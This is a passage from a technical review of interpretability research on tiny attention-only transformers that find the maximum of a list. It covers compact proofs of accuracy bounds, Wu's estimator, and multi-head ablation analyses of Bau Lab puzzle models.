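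Gross and colleagues' models may well do the same. Their query side includes the last position's vector, and a large contribution from it would make the query pattern flat. Such a contribution would also be consistent with their ablation, which left that vector in place. This explanation is only plausible, because their published averages don't separate the vector's contribution from that of the number embeddings.

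### Lists padded with zeros

Thaker's preprint *Mechanistic Interpretability of Transformers* used another attention-only model with one layer, one head, a width of 32 and a vocabulary of 64. The model had to find the maximum of a list of one to ten numbers, with zeros filling the unused places so that the input was always ten tokens long. It reached about 99.92 per cent accuracy on new lists.

Padding the lists with zeros makes this a weaker test of variable length than it sounds. Zero is the smallest number in the vocabulary, so the padding never changes the maximum, and the task is really max-of-10 with many zeros. If all ten lengths are equally likely, at least nine lists in ten also end in a zero, so the query nearly always comes from the same number. High accuracy on such lists is little evidence that the scores would rise correctly after a different last number.

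Thaker's models for lists of two or three numbers did worse, levelling off at about 96 per cent accuracy. The mistakes were mostly between close numbers. One model answered 53 for the pair 53, 54 and 6 for the pair 7, 6. Thaker suggests that some of the test pairs never appeared in training, whereas the longer lists provided many examples of two close numbers together. The amount of data may also have mattered, since 64 numbers give only 4,096 possible pairs.

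Another of the mistakes is harder to reconcile with the regular scores that Gross and colleagues found. For the pair 49, 53, the model output 49. With a slope of 1.236, 53 would get about 140 times the weight of 49, so either this model's scores were much flatter or less regular, or its OV circuit failed to copy 53. In one failed example that Thaker plots, attention is split across both numbers. That suggests a problem with the scores, but a split alone shouldn't produce a wrong answer if the larger number has more weight and is copied well. Thaker examined attention patterns and left analyzing the weights to future work, so the preprint provides only weak support for the attention half of the mechanism and doesn't test the copying half.

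Thaker's most informative result may be the model's failure on another task, which was to output the larger of two numbers digit by digit. Each number had up to five digits, and every digit was a separate token. Accuracy stayed at around 60 per cent with one layer and one head. For 80828 and 31326, the model answered 81826, copying some digits from one number and some from the other, each in its correct position. A score that rises with the size of a token doesn't solve this task, because the right digit to copy depends on which whole number is larger. Accuracy rose to almost 100 per cent with two layers and two heads, but Thaker changed both at once, so it isn't clear which change the task required.

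### Other solutions open to a single head

The architecture allowed mechanisms other than the one Gross and colleagues' models learned. For example, a model could have used the direct path to output the last number by default, with the head attending elsewhere only when an earlier number was larger. The attention scores would then have depended heavily on the last number, and the direct path would have been strong. In the trained models, the query pattern is nearly flat and the direct path is weak, which rules this out.

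A head could find the maximum even without selective attention. Suppose it gave all four positions equal weight, and attending to a number raised only that number's logit, by an amount that increased with the number. In a list without repeats, the largest number would get the highest logit. For the largest number to also beat three copies of the number just below it, each amount would have to be more than three times the previous one, making the amount for 63 about 10³⁰ times the amount for 0. That is hardly practical, but a head could have combined a gentler increase with selective attention. The measured slope shows that the trained heads select the maximum mostly through their attention scores.

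This solution recurred across 151 seeds, which is good evidence that training reliably finds it in this architecture. The evidence for a universal head is slightly weaker. The scores put numbers in order across the whole range, and position hardly matters, but the head can't reliably copy a 3, so it does not select the maximum for every value.

The number of heads, by contrast, was fixed at one before training began, so that head had to do nearly all the work for every part of the range. The result would have been the same whether training tends to concentrate the task in one head or to spread it over as many as are available.

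## How much of a model's accuracy does the explanation account for?

If a head finds the maximum by attending to larger numbers and copying them, we should be able to use this explanation to prove with little computation that the model is accurate. Checking a few tables of scores and logits should be enough, whereas without the explanation we would have to run the model on every possible list to be certain. Gross and colleagues tested this idea. Their models are right 99.92 per cent of the time, but the proofs that rely most on the explanation guarantee an accuracy of only about 30 to 70 per cent.

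### Compact proofs and worst cases

A lower bound on accuracy is a number that the true accuracy can't fall below. Gross and colleagues prove each bound with a computation that takes a model's weights and returns a number, together with a general argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The argument is short and covers every model, so they measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the computation. A proof is compact if its computation takes far fewer operations than running the model on every input.

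The proof also has to deal with the parts of the model that the explanation leaves out. An ordinary ablation might set these parts to zero, but to get a guarantee, Gross and colleagues have to give them the most damaging values possible, which they call a "pessimal ablation".

One could also run the model on some of the lists and count the rest as wrong, which gives a lower bound on accuracy that rises in proportion to the compute used. In a talk, the *Compact Proofs* team (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used this as the baseline that an explanation has to beat. The table shows the results of their main proofs as averages and standard deviations over the 151 models.

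| Proof | What it uses | Estimated operations | Guaranteed accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | nothing about the mechanism | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92 ± 0.15 |
| Cubic | the split into QK circuit, OV circuit and direct path | 2²⁵ | 95.31 ± 0.87 |
| Sub-cubic | scores that rise with the number | 2²¹ | 70.2 ± 3.3 |
| Low-rank QK | a simplified score table as well | 2²² | 67.5 ± 3.5 |
| Quadratic QK | the same, with a cheaper limit on the error | 2²¹ | 31.6 ± 3.7 |
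| Quadratic QK and direct path | the same, with a simplified direct path | 2²¹ | 28.3 ± 3.6 |

All the compact proofs easily beat the baseline. The cubic proof uses much less compute than efficient code would need to run the model on 1 per cent of the lists. The last four proofs use about the same amount of compute because they all include the compute-heavy step of multiplying out the OV table.

### The cubic proof

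The cubic proof relies on a property of softmax. If *m* is the maximum and *c* is any wrong answer, the lead of *m* over *c* is

$$\ell_m-\ell_c=\frac{\sum_i e^{s_i}\,(a_{i,m}-a_{i,c})}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of item *i*, and $a_{i,c}$ is the logit that *c* would get if all the attention went to item *i*, including the direct path's contribution. The denominator is always positive, so only the numerator decides which answer wins, and the numerator is a sum with one term for each item. If we ignore position, the numerator for the list 3, 5, 9, 4 is the average of the numerators for 3, 3, 9, 4 and 5, 5, 9, 4. A model that gets both of those lists right must therefore get 3, 5, 9, 4 right too.

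Gross and colleagues only have to check lists with at most three distinct numbers: the maximum, the last number and one other. The number of combinations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, which gives the proof its name. They assume the numbers are in the least favourable order of positions. The proof counts a list as correct only if all the simpler lists made from its numbers pass, so it misses some lists that the model gets right.

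The cubic proof saves much more computation on longer lists. Brute force on lists of 20 would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, whereas the proof takes under two minutes and guarantees an accuracy of 88.4 per cent. It guarantees 94.1 per cent for lists of five and 91.4 per cent for lists of ten.

Despite these high figures, the cubic proof barely tests the explanation, because it never uses the fact that larger numbers get higher scores. Gross and colleagues note that the same reasoning applies to other tasks where a model retrieves one item from a list. The proof also depends on the model having a single head. With two heads, the lead would be a sum of two fractions with different denominators, and the averaging step would not work without changes.

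### Proofs that use the mechanism

Proofs that use less compute can't check every combination of three numbers, so they have to rely on the mechanism. Attention scores rise with the number, whatever the last number is, so a number far below the maximum gets little attention, and what the head would copy from it hardly matters. Gross and colleagues choose a minimum gap for each combination of maximum, last number and count of smaller numbers. They then assume that every smaller number at least that far below the maximum adds the most damaging logits found anywhere in that range. If the right answer still has the highest logit, all those lists count as correct. Lists with a closer runner-up count as wrong.

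The bounds are easier to interpret when each is converted to the single gap *g* that would produce it. The share of lists in which every smaller number is at least *g* below the maximum is about ((65 − *g*)/64)⁴, so the sub-cubic bound of 70.2 per cent corresponds to a gap of between 6 and 7, and the quadratic QK bound of 31.6 per cent to a gap of 17. The models themselves need much smaller gaps. For the seed 123 model, Gross and colleagues report that the gaps are typically between 1 and 5, and that relying on them would leave out about 6.9 per cent of lists.

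The low-rank QK proof replaces the score table with a simpler version, dominated by the pattern that rises with the number, and bounds the error. The guarantee falls only from 70.2 to 67.5 per cent. Because a much simpler description of the scores supports nearly the same guarantee, this is good evidence for the attention half of the explanation. This type of proof tends to give higher guarantees for models whose score tables are closer to rank one. In one version of the proof, the ratio of the first two singular values accounts for 41 per cent of the variation in the guarantee between models.

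None of these compact proofs puts the copying half of the explanation to a comparable test. Each proof multiplies out the OV table in full and looks up its entries, because Gross and colleagues found no way to bound it with less computation. They see this as a sign that they don't understand how the model copies 64 numbers using only 32 dimensions.

### How small errors compound

Raising the attended number by one adds about 6.9 to a score before division by √32, so the leftover of at most 1.85 in the seed 123 model's score table is only about a quarter of that increase. But finding the 1.85 requires multiplying four matrices. Gross and colleagues tried several ways to bound the leftover with less computation.

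| Method | Limit on the change | Equivalent steps between numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply out some of them, then compare entries within rows | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Largest singular value of the full product | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| Largest singular values of the four matrices, multiplied | 43 | 6 |
| Compare entries within rows, one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
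| Overall sizes (Frobenius norms) of the four matrices, multiplied | 2,732 | 396 |

The quadratic QK proof uses the method that gives 97. A leftover worth up to 14 steps could cancel the maximum's advantage over a number 14 below it. The proof therefore covers only lists with a very wide gap between the maximum and the next-largest number, which is why its guarantee is so low.

The limits grow because they allow for all the errors having the same sign. Each entry in the product of the four matrices is a sum of 32³, or 32,768, terms. If the terms were all the same size, their sum would typically be about 181 times that size with random signs, but 32,768 times that size with matching signs. The leftover matrices look like noise, so most of the terms cancel, but a proof that never multiplies the matrices out can't rule out that the signs all match.

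Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short, human-readable reason why such errors cancel. Extra layers make the problem worse because each adds matrices through which errors can grow. In their talk, they suggest sampling, fine-tuning the model to remove the noise, or replacing the proof with a heuristic argument.

### What a loose bound means

A loose bound may show that the explanation is incomplete. Gross and colleagues propose using the length and tightness of proofs to measure how well researchers understand a model. On this view, the low guarantees reveal gaps in understanding that better interpretability methods should close. One gap is the lack of a compact account of the OV circuit. Another is the unexplained remainder of the score table, which is somewhat larger than random noise would produce.

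But they also argue that even a good explanation should often give a weaker bound. An explanation compresses the model, and compression usually loses detail. The proof then has to cover the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out, even if the missing detail does no harm in the real model.

The accuracy a proof guarantees can depend heavily on how we combine worst cases. Suppose one part of a model adds between 0 and 10 to the right answer's lead, depending on some number in the list, and another part always subtracts exactly what the first adds. The true effect is zero. If we take the worst case of each part separately, we get −10, even though no single number could make the first part add 0 and the second subtract 10. Gross and colleagues reduce this kind of error by splitting off the average of one part and combining it with the other before taking the worst case. The sub-cubic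 proof guarantees 70.2 per cent accuracy with this adjustment and 34.9 per cent without it, although the account of the mechanism is the same.

A cruder limit on the direct path had an even larger effect, reducing the guarantee in one version of the proof to 57 lists, or about 3.4 in a million. Those are probably lists that repeat a single number, such as 40, 40, 40, 40, because about 57 of the 64 numbers are large enough for the head to copy reliably. The direct path is small in the trained models, so the low guarantee is due far more to the method of proof than to the model.

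Pessimism also explains most of the drop from 67.5 to 31.6 per cent, since those two proofs differ mainly in how they bound the same small remainder. The large gap between the cubic bound and the lower sub-cubic one is harder to explain. The sub-cubic proof separately treats several parts that the cubic proof considers together, and nobody has shown how much of the loss a better account of copying would recover. Although a high bound is strong evidence that an explanation captures what matters for accuracy, a low bound is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

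### Estimating accuracy without a guarantee

Wu's estimator, which the Alignment Research Center published in January 2024, gives up the guarantee to treat the errors more realistically. It uses only a model's weights to calculate its "soft accuracy", the average probability the model gives to the right answer. For lists of ten distinct numbers, the method works as follows.

1. Fix the maximum and the last number, and read off the score of the maximum and the distribution of scores that any other item might get.
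2. Summarise each distribution as ten equally likely bins, keeping only the average of each bin.
3. Estimate the attention weights as if the scores of the other nine items were independent of one another, then average over the possible last numbers.
4. Combine these weights with the OV table and the direct path to estimate a distribution for each logit, again treating the contributions as independent.
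5. Estimate the probability of the right answer from the logits, and average over all possible maxima.

Wu assumes that the errors are unrelated, whereas a proof has to allow for them all lining up. The calculation takes about three seconds. For one thoroughly trained model, it gave a soft accuracy of 0.99992, compared with a true value of 0.99990.

That close match is weak evidence, because any method that overlooked a nearly perfect model's faults would also give an answer near 1. Wu therefore added random noise to every parameter and compared the estimated and measured soft accuracy of 100 models altered this way. The estimates followed the measured values but were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Sampling is a strong alternative, since running a model on 400 random lists would give a standard error of at most 2.5 points.

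Part of the problem may be that Wu assumes how much attention an item gets is independent of which logits it raises, although the same number determines both. This could matter because, in these models, the numbers just below the maximum get the most stray attention.

Wu also left open whether the estimate counts as a full explanation under "surprise accounting". This method adds up, in bits, how surprising the steps of an explanation are and how surprising the model's accuracy remains afterwards. For a full explanation, the total should be at most roughly the number of parameters. Wu strongly suspected that the estimator would exceed this limit, but had not done the full calculation.

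### Bounding the number of unusual lists

One can also keep the guarantee while being less pessimistic about the inputs. *Using the probabilistic method to bound the performance of toy transformers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from the idea that a model may learn a method that works only on typical inputs. For example, 100 fair coin tosses give fewer than 35 or more than 65 heads only about 0.17 per cent of the time, so a model could assume the count is between those limits and almost never fail.

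The post's example of an unusual input for a one-head max-of-k model is a long list of 62s followed by a single 63, which the 62s can together outweigh. Such failures are rare on random lists. With a slope of 1.236, the idealised head would fail this way on about one in 5,000 lists of 20 numbers.

The post uses the same numerator as the cubic proof. For a fixed maximum and last number, let $f(x_i)$ be the amount that item *i* adds to a wrong answer's advantage, with an allowance for the worst effect of position on the logits. The wrong answer can win only if these amounts add up to more than zero. Leaving aside the effect of position on the scores, a standard result called a Chernoff bound limits how often that happens. For any positive λ,

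$$P\Big(\sum_i f(x_i)>0\Big)\;\leq\;\prod_i \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda f(x_i)}\big]$$

The product needs only one average for each position, so the computation stays manageable for long lists. A numerical search finds a good value of λ. Adding the bounds for all the wrong answers gives an upper bound on the chance of any error, and averaging over the possible maxima gives a lower bound on accuracy. Fixing the maximum makes the items slightly dependent, so the post considers separately each set of positions the maximum could occupy.

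This approach could avoid some of the waste in the sub-cubic proof, which rejects every list whose runner-up is too close, even though most of those lists may cause no error. The post recommends it for long lists, since short ones are easier to check case by case. The post gives no numerical bound for a trained model, so we don't know how tight the bound would be in practice.

### From hand-written proofs to larger models

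Researchers had to devise these proofs by hand for a particular model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how they might automate the process with a crosscoder, a separate network trained to reconstruct the activations of many layers from one shared set of features. The proof follows the reconstruction error through the model. If layer *l* can magnify a difference by at most $K_l$ and adds a new error of at most $\delta_l$, the total error satisfies

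$$\varepsilon_l \leq K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+\delta_l$$

Errors can compound across layers here too. If each layer could double an error, ten layers could multiply it by about 1,000. The resulting bounds are too loose to guarantee anything about the full model, although they are informative within a single MLP layer.

Part of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron. Adding a penalty for these interactions during training made the crosscoder's features easier to treat separately. In a small story-writing model, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved about 60 per cent of an MLP layer's performance, compared with 10 per cent for an ordinary crosscoder. However, a very strong penalty halved the quality of the full reconstruction in the layer tested.

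ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, includes a recurrent network with 432 parameters that finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy. Two of its neurons together track the largest positive number so far, without any attention. ARC has worked out what several of the neurons do, but has not been able to use this to estimate the network's accuracy as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computation.

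## What happens when the model has several heads?

A model trained with several heads can select the maximum with one head or divide the work among several. The most direct evidence comes from a four-head model that Bau Lab released in April 2026. According to unreviewed analyses, one of its heads attends almost entirely to the maximum, but interfering with another head also causes many errors. The published figures don't show whether the first head could do the task alone.

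### What each arrangement predicts

An analyst can look at where each head attends, remove one head at a time, keep one head and remove the rest, or measure how much each head adds to the difference between the right answer's score and the highest score of any wrong answer. The analyst should break down the results of each test by the value of the maximum.

| Arrangement | Attention to the maximum | Removing one head | Keeping only one head | Lead that each head adds |
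|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal head working alone | One head attends to it at every value | Errors at every value if that head goes, few otherwise | That head is right at every value | Nearly all from one head, at every value |
| Partition | Each head attends to it only within its own range | Errors only when the maximum is in that head's range | Right only in that range | From a different head in each range |
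| Redundant ensemble | Several heads attend to it at every value | Few errors anywhere | Each head is mostly right at every value | Shared among heads at every value |
| Different subtasks | Depends on the subtasks | Errors of a particular kind, possibly at every value | No head is reliable | Only the sum gives a dependable lead |

The breakdown matters because averages can hide whether the heads divide the lists between them. If two heads each put half of their attention on the maximum on average, they might both do so on every list, or one might attend fully to maxima below 32 and the other to maxima from 32 upwards.

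Removing a head can't show what it could do alone, because other heads may compensate for its loss. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) removed the 96 heads of a translation model one at a time. Only 8 of the removals made a statistically significant difference, and half of those improved the translations. Most heads were therefore redundant as long as the others remained, but this doesn't mean that the model could have lost the other 88 together.

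The result also depends on how a head is removed. Setting a head's output to zero removes everything it adds, including any part that is the same for every list. That constant part can't help identify the maximum, but the other components may have adapted to it during training. Replacing the output with its average across lists keeps the constant part and removes only what varies, so it is the better test of whether a head supplies information.

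### The Bau Lab models

Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* is a series of small trained networks for the public to reverse-engineer. The lab publishes their weights and training scripts. Two of the networks find the maximum of a list. Puzzle 1a is a one-layer model for single digits, and Puzzle 1b is a two-layer model for numbers split into tens and ones. Both consist only of attention layers, and Bau Lab reports 100 per cent accuracy for each. Submissions closed on 30 April 2026, but the puzzle's page has no solution and none of the submitted notebooks.

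An unreviewed post, *How to read Head 3's OV matrix after finding max-selective attention*, describes the first model in more detail. The model has four heads, numbered 0 to 3, and a residual stream of 64 numbers. Its vocabulary contains the ten digits and four special tokens, one of which marks where the model gives its answer. The post's example list has five digits.

This model is simpler in one way than those of Gross and colleagues, because its last token is always the answer marker. In their models the last token was one of the numbers in the list, so both the query and the direct path could depend on it. Here, for lists of a fixed length, every head has a constant query and the direct path adds the same logits for every list, so all the information about the digits has to come through the heads.

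The model doesn't need several heads for their extra dimensions either. Each head's value vectors have 16 dimensions, and ideal copying of ten digits needs an OV table of rank at least nine. One head could therefore copy all ten digits without the compression that complicated the 64-number models.

### Where the four heads attend

The post measured attention from the answer marker on a stratified sample of 10,000 lists. The attention columns show averages, and "smaller digits" is one minus the sum of the other two.

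| Head | Lists where its top-scoring digit is the maximum | Attention on the maximum | Attention on special tokens | Attention on smaller digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 0.175 | 0.824 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 4% | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 61% | 0.439 | 0.557 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 100% | 0.990 | 0.002 | 0.009 |

Head 3 closely matches the attention half of the universal-head hypothesis. It favoured a maximum digit on every list in the sample, and the post reports that this holds across different values of the maximum. Its attention is also sharper than in the one-head models. If its scores rose evenly and the sample had equal numbers of random lists for each maximum, an average weight of 0.99 would imply a slope of a little over 4, compared with 1.236 for Gross and colleagues' models.

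Heads 0 and 2 attend to the maximum much more on some lists than on others, which their averages hide. On the 39 per cent of lists where Head 2's top digit isn't the maximum, at least one smaller digit gets more attention than any copy of the maximum. Smaller digits get very little attention, so the maximum must also get very little on these lists. Nearly all of Head 2's attention to the maximum must therefore come from the other 61 per cent of lists, where it averages about 0.7. By the same reasoning, Head 0 puts about a third of its attention on the maximum in half of the lists and almost none in the rest.

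So both heads attend to the maximum on some lists and to special tokens on others. With a constant query, only the digits and their positions can determine which of the two a head does. A head might, for example, score the digits from 4 to 9 above the special tokens and the digits from 0 to 3 below them, so that it attends to the maximum only when the maximum is at least 4. This would be a partial partition, because the head's range would overlap with that of a head that covers all the digits. The averages are compatible with this, but they don't show which digits each head attends to.

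Head 1 puts no measurable attention on any digit, so its output should be nearly the same for every list of a given length. It can therefore provide almost no information about the maximum.

These figures concern only the QK circuit. The post proposes examining Head 3's OV circuit next. This would mean computing a ten-by-ten table of how strongly attending to each digit raises the logit for each possible answer, and repeating this for each of the five positions. The post doesn't report the result, so Head 3 might attend to every maximum without copying all of them well.

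### What happens when the attention is cut

Another puzzle-solver posted informal working notes on what appears to be the same model. The notes also describe four heads with vectors of 16 numbers, lists of five digits and a final answer marker. They describe Head 1 as redundant and focus on the attention that Heads 2 and 3 pay to the maximum. Since head numbers are arbitrary, two separately trained models would be unlikely to match this closely.

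The notes' author reduced the attention from the answer marker to the maximum and measured the accuracy.

| Attention to the maximum set to zero in | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Head 2 | 64% |
| Head 3 | 70% |
| Heads 2 and 3 | 44% |

Restoring attention to about 8 per cent of its original strength in Head 2 and about 17 per cent in Head 3 was enough for full accuracy. The author concluded that attention to the maximum wasn't what mattered in these heads.

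That conclusion doesn't follow, because the effect of the intervention depends on what the author scaled. The "score" in the notes could mean the number before the softmax or the weight after it. Setting the number before the softmax to zero doesn't remove the attention, since a score of zero still gets a positive weight. If the author set the final weight to zero instead, they may or may not have rescaled the head's remaining weights to sum to one.

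Rescaling could explain the rapid recovery. The table applies it to a list on which Head 3 has its average weights.

| Share of the weight on the maximum that is kept | Attention on the maximum | On smaller digits | On special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.16 |

At 10 per cent, the head still attends mostly to the maximum, so we expect the right answer. At zero, it attends mostly to smaller digits instead and may raise the logit for the wrong one. Without rescaling, the maximum would still get about 12 times as much weight as the smaller digits at 10 per cent, and Head 3 would output almost nothing at zero. With or without rescaling, a quick recovery doesn't show that the attention was unimportant.

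The same cut would affect Head 2 differently. Most of its other attention is on special tokens, so with rescaling it would usually produce the output it normally gives when it doesn't respond to the list. If Head 2 responds only to certain maxima, that output would wrongly indicate to the rest of the model that the maximum wasn't one of them. The fall to 64 per cent is good evidence that Head 2's attention can change the answer, but it doesn't measure how well the model would do without Head 2.

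The notes compare these accuracies with a chance level of 10 per cent, which is too low if the test lists were random. The maximum of five random digits is 9 about 41 per cent of the time, so a model that always answered 9 would get 41 per cent right. On such lists, an accuracy of 44 per cent after both cuts would be very little evidence that the other components identify the maximum. The same result would be much stronger evidence if each maximum appeared equally often in the test lists.

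The notes also suggest that the direct path supplies some of the remaining signal. The residual stream at the answer marker starts out the same for every list, so the direct path can supply at most a default answer.

### Do certain pairs of heads suffice?

The notes also describe a separate experiment that removed whole heads, and conclude that the model needs one head from each of two groups, {0, 1} and {2, 3}. Any such pair was enough, but two heads from the same group were not.

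Heads 2 and 3 attend to the maximum more than the other heads do, so it seems odd that the model fails with only those two but works when either is paired with Head 1. The reason may be that the author replaced the outputs of removed heads with zeros, in which case losing even a constant output can matter. Suppose Head 3's OV circuit raises the logits of large digits too much, and Head 1 corrects this by the same amount on every list. Replacing Head 1's output with zeros would then cause errors, even though that output carries no information about the list, while replacing it with its average would cause none.

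The notes attribute 65 per cent of the right answer's logit to Head 3, about 6 per cent to the direct path and only 0.8 per cent to Head 1, leaving roughly 28 per cent for Heads 0 and 2. These shares don't rule out the correction just described. On a list whose maximum is 7, a head that lowers the logit for 8 and leaves the logit for 7 unchanged has no share in the right answer's logit, but it increases that answer's lead over 8. A head that raises all ten logits by the same large amount has a large share but doesn't affect the answer.

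The pair result also conflicts with the attention figures, which is a more serious problem. Heads 1 and 2 supposedly suffice together, yet Head 1 is practically constant, and Head 2 attends almost entirely to special tokens on 39 per cent of the sampled lists. On those lists the pair would produce nearly the same output, and so nearly always the same answer. If the sample has equal numbers of each maximum, those lists must include at least four different maxima, and the pair would get many of them wrong.

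The pair result most likely comes from a few examples. Elsewhere the notes compare the five arrangements of one 2 and four 1s, and report that Head 2 alone gives the right answer in certain cases. The arrangements are a reasonable check that the position of the 2 doesn't matter, but they provide no evidence about a list whose maximum is 8.

### How attention can mislead

A head's effect on the answer depends on both its attention and its OV circuit. Suppose the list is 3, 7, 2, 5, 1, and full attention to the 7 raises the logit for 7 relative to the logit for 5 by 2 in Head 3 and by 10 in Head 2. If Head 3 attends to the 7 with a weight of 0.99 and Head 2 with a weight of only 0.7, Head 3 adds about 2 to the logit difference and Head 2 adds 7. Someone looking only at an attention plot would identify Head 3 as the selector, although Head 2 would have about three and a half times as much influence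 on the choice between 7 and 5.

The OV circuits of several heads could also jointly determine the output. Head 3 might raise the logits for 7 and 8 equally whenever it attends to a 7, while Head 2 lowers the logit for 8. Head 3 would then select the right token, but the model would need both heads to output 7. A head can also help identify the maximum without attending to it. If Head 2 attends to special tokens only when every digit is below 4, its output on such a list rules out six of the ten possible answers.

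Researchers have found the same mismatch in larger models. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes an ablation study of a translation model in which some heads with clear attention patterns were dispensable and some with less readable patterns were critical.

### A test that would settle it

There are only 100,000 lists of five digits, so one can test the Puzzle 1a model on all of them. Both analyses treat its logits as a sum of contributions from the direct path and the four heads. If that is right, one run over all the lists is enough.

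1. For every list, record how much each head adds to each of the ten logits.
2. Average each head's contributions, giving equal weight to each maximum. A plain average over random lists would lean towards 9, and replacing a head with it would favour that answer.
3. For each of the 16 possible sets of heads, keep the real contributions of the heads in the set and use the averages for the others. Add the direct path and find the answer.
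4. Report the accuracy separately for each maximum, along with the amount that each head adds to the lead over the closest rival.

Because the heads run in parallel, removing one can't change what another does, and step 3 needs only addition. In a deeper model, removing an earlier head may change what later heads do, so an analyst would have to rerun the model for each set of heads.

If Head 3 alone gave the right answer for all ten maxima, it would be a universal head that also copies correctly. Removing it would then show whether the other heads act as a backup. If Head 3 alone failed only on some maxima, such as 6 to 8, and Head 2 corrected those, the model would combine a broad selector with a partial partition. If errors were spread evenly across the maxima and disappeared only when Heads 2 and 3 were both present, that would suggest the two heads perform different subtasks.

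A quick preliminary check needs only the OV table that the unreviewed post on Head 3 proposes, with the direct path and the other heads' average contributions added to each of its ten rows. If the attended digit has the highest logit in every row by a comfortable margin, Head 3 should be able to do almost the whole task alone, since 99 per cent of its attention is already in the right place.

The unreviewed post *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle* presents a solution to the lab's next puzzle, which asks for the number of different symbols in a sequence. It reports that replacing a second-layer head with its average reduced accuracy to zero when that head's symbols were present and left it at 100 per cent when they were absent. An equivalent test for the maximum task would group lists by their maximum.

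### Why two-digit numbers are harder

When a number occupies two tokens, its size isn't available at either token. The tens digit of the answer is easy to find because it is the largest tens digit in the list, but the ones digit isn't always the largest ones digit. For 38, 41 and 29, choosing the largest digit in each place gives 49, which isn't in the list. On five random numbers from 0 to 99, that rule would give the right answer about 31 per cent of the time.

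The ones digits should matter only when the tens digits are equal. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) describes comparing four-digit numbers the same way, as a series of subskills in which each digit matters only if all the earlier ones tie. A single attention score can reproduce this order if it gives the tens digit enough weight. Suppose the score is *a* times the tens digit plus *b* times the ones digit. The hardest case is a step such as 29 to 30, where the tens digit rises by one and the ones digit falls by nine, so *a* must be greater than 9*b*.

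| Weight on tens | Weight on ones | Score of 29 | Score of 30 | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 19 | 15 | 29 |
| 9 | 1 | 27 | 27 | tie |
| 10 | 1 | 29 | 30 | 30 |
| 20 | 1 | 49 | 60 | 30 |

The smallest gap between the scores of any two numbers is *b* or *a* − 9*b*, whichever is less. When *a* is exactly ten times *b*, the two are equal and the scores are evenly spaced. A higher ratio of *a* to *b* keeps the numbers in the right order but wastes some of the range of scores on the jumps between tens.

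### Why one head in one layer can't do it

The score needs both digits at the same position, but in a one-layer model each position has information only about its own token. A short calculation shows that a single head without MLPs therefore fails. The calculation uses the ones digit that the model should output for each of these four lists.

| List | Maximum | Ones digit of the answer |
|---|---|---|
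| 41, 29 | 41 | 1 |
| 49, 21 | 49 | 9 |
| 21, 49 | 49 | 9 |
| 29, 41 | 41 | 1 |

As in Gross and colleagues' cubic proof, only the numerator decides whether 1 or 9 has the higher logit, and it is a sum with one term for each token. Let $T_{42}$ be the part that comes from the tens digits when they appear in the order 4, 2, and $U_{19}$ the part from the ones digits in the order 1, 9. Positive values favour the answer 1. The tokens that are the same in all four lists, and the direct path, can be absorbed into these terms. The model needs

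$$T_{42}+U_{19}>0,\quad T_{24}+U_{91}>0,\quad T_{42}+U_{91}<0,\quad T_{24}+U_{19}<0$$

Adding the first two conditions makes the total of all four terms positive, while adding the last two makes it negative, so no weights can satisfy all four conditions, however large the head is. The query can't resolve this contradiction, because the tens digit of the answer is 4 in every case. The argument doesn't apply to several heads in one layer, because their outputs have different denominators.

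This obstacle probably contributed to the failure of Thaker's model with one layer and one head, which mixed digits from two five-digit numbers. Thaker reports that for 88101 and 89268 the model output 88108, so it wasn't just choosing the larger digit in each place, which would have given the correct answer, 89268. He suggests, but didn't test, that in the successful version two heads could keep track of the two numbers while a second layer could store which was larger.

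### Two ways to combine the digits

A two-layer attention-only model could compare two-digit numbers as follows. This method is constructed by hand, like the head for single tokens, and the trained model in Puzzle 1b may do something else.

1. At each ones digit, a first-layer head attends to the token just before it and copies the tens digit into an empty part of the residual stream. In the list 38, 41, 29, the position of the 1 then holds both a 4 and a 1.
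2. At the last position, a second-layer head uses a constant query. Its key for each number is ten times the tens digit plus the ones digit, so the three numbers score 38β, 41β and 29β.
3. The positions of the ones digits also get a bonus larger than 99β. Without it, the head might attend to a tens digit, whose position doesn't hold a complete number.
4. The head copies both digits of the selected number into separate blocks, from which the model can read its answer.

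The first step works because the tens digit comes first. The second-layer head is a universal head as defined so far, but it depends on the first-layer head for a different subtask. Removing the first-layer head would ruin the comparison, but this wouldn't show that the two heads share the selection.

Alternatively, the model could compare the digits in stages. One first-layer head would again copy each tens digit to the ones digit beside it. Another would find the largest tens digit, here 4, and write it at the last position. The second layer could then use a query that matches numbers beginning with 4. If each number scored β times its ones digit, plus 10β for a match, then 38, 41 and 29 would score 8β, 11β and 9β.

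The staged version needs the scores of complete numbers to span only 19β, compared with 99β for the constant query. But its second-layer head has to match ten possible tens digits, which takes a more complicated score table than putting numbers in order. Neither method uses MLPs. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) reports a different approach in the language model Qwen2.5-7B, where a head copies the first of two numbers to the second and MLP neurons compare them.

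Replacing the second-layer query with its average over many lists would help distinguish the two constructions in the Puzzle 1b model. The constant-query version would still work. In the staged version, the query would no longer indicate which tens digit to select, so the head could choose 29 over 41 because 9 is larger than 1.

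## How do heads divide the work in similar tasks?

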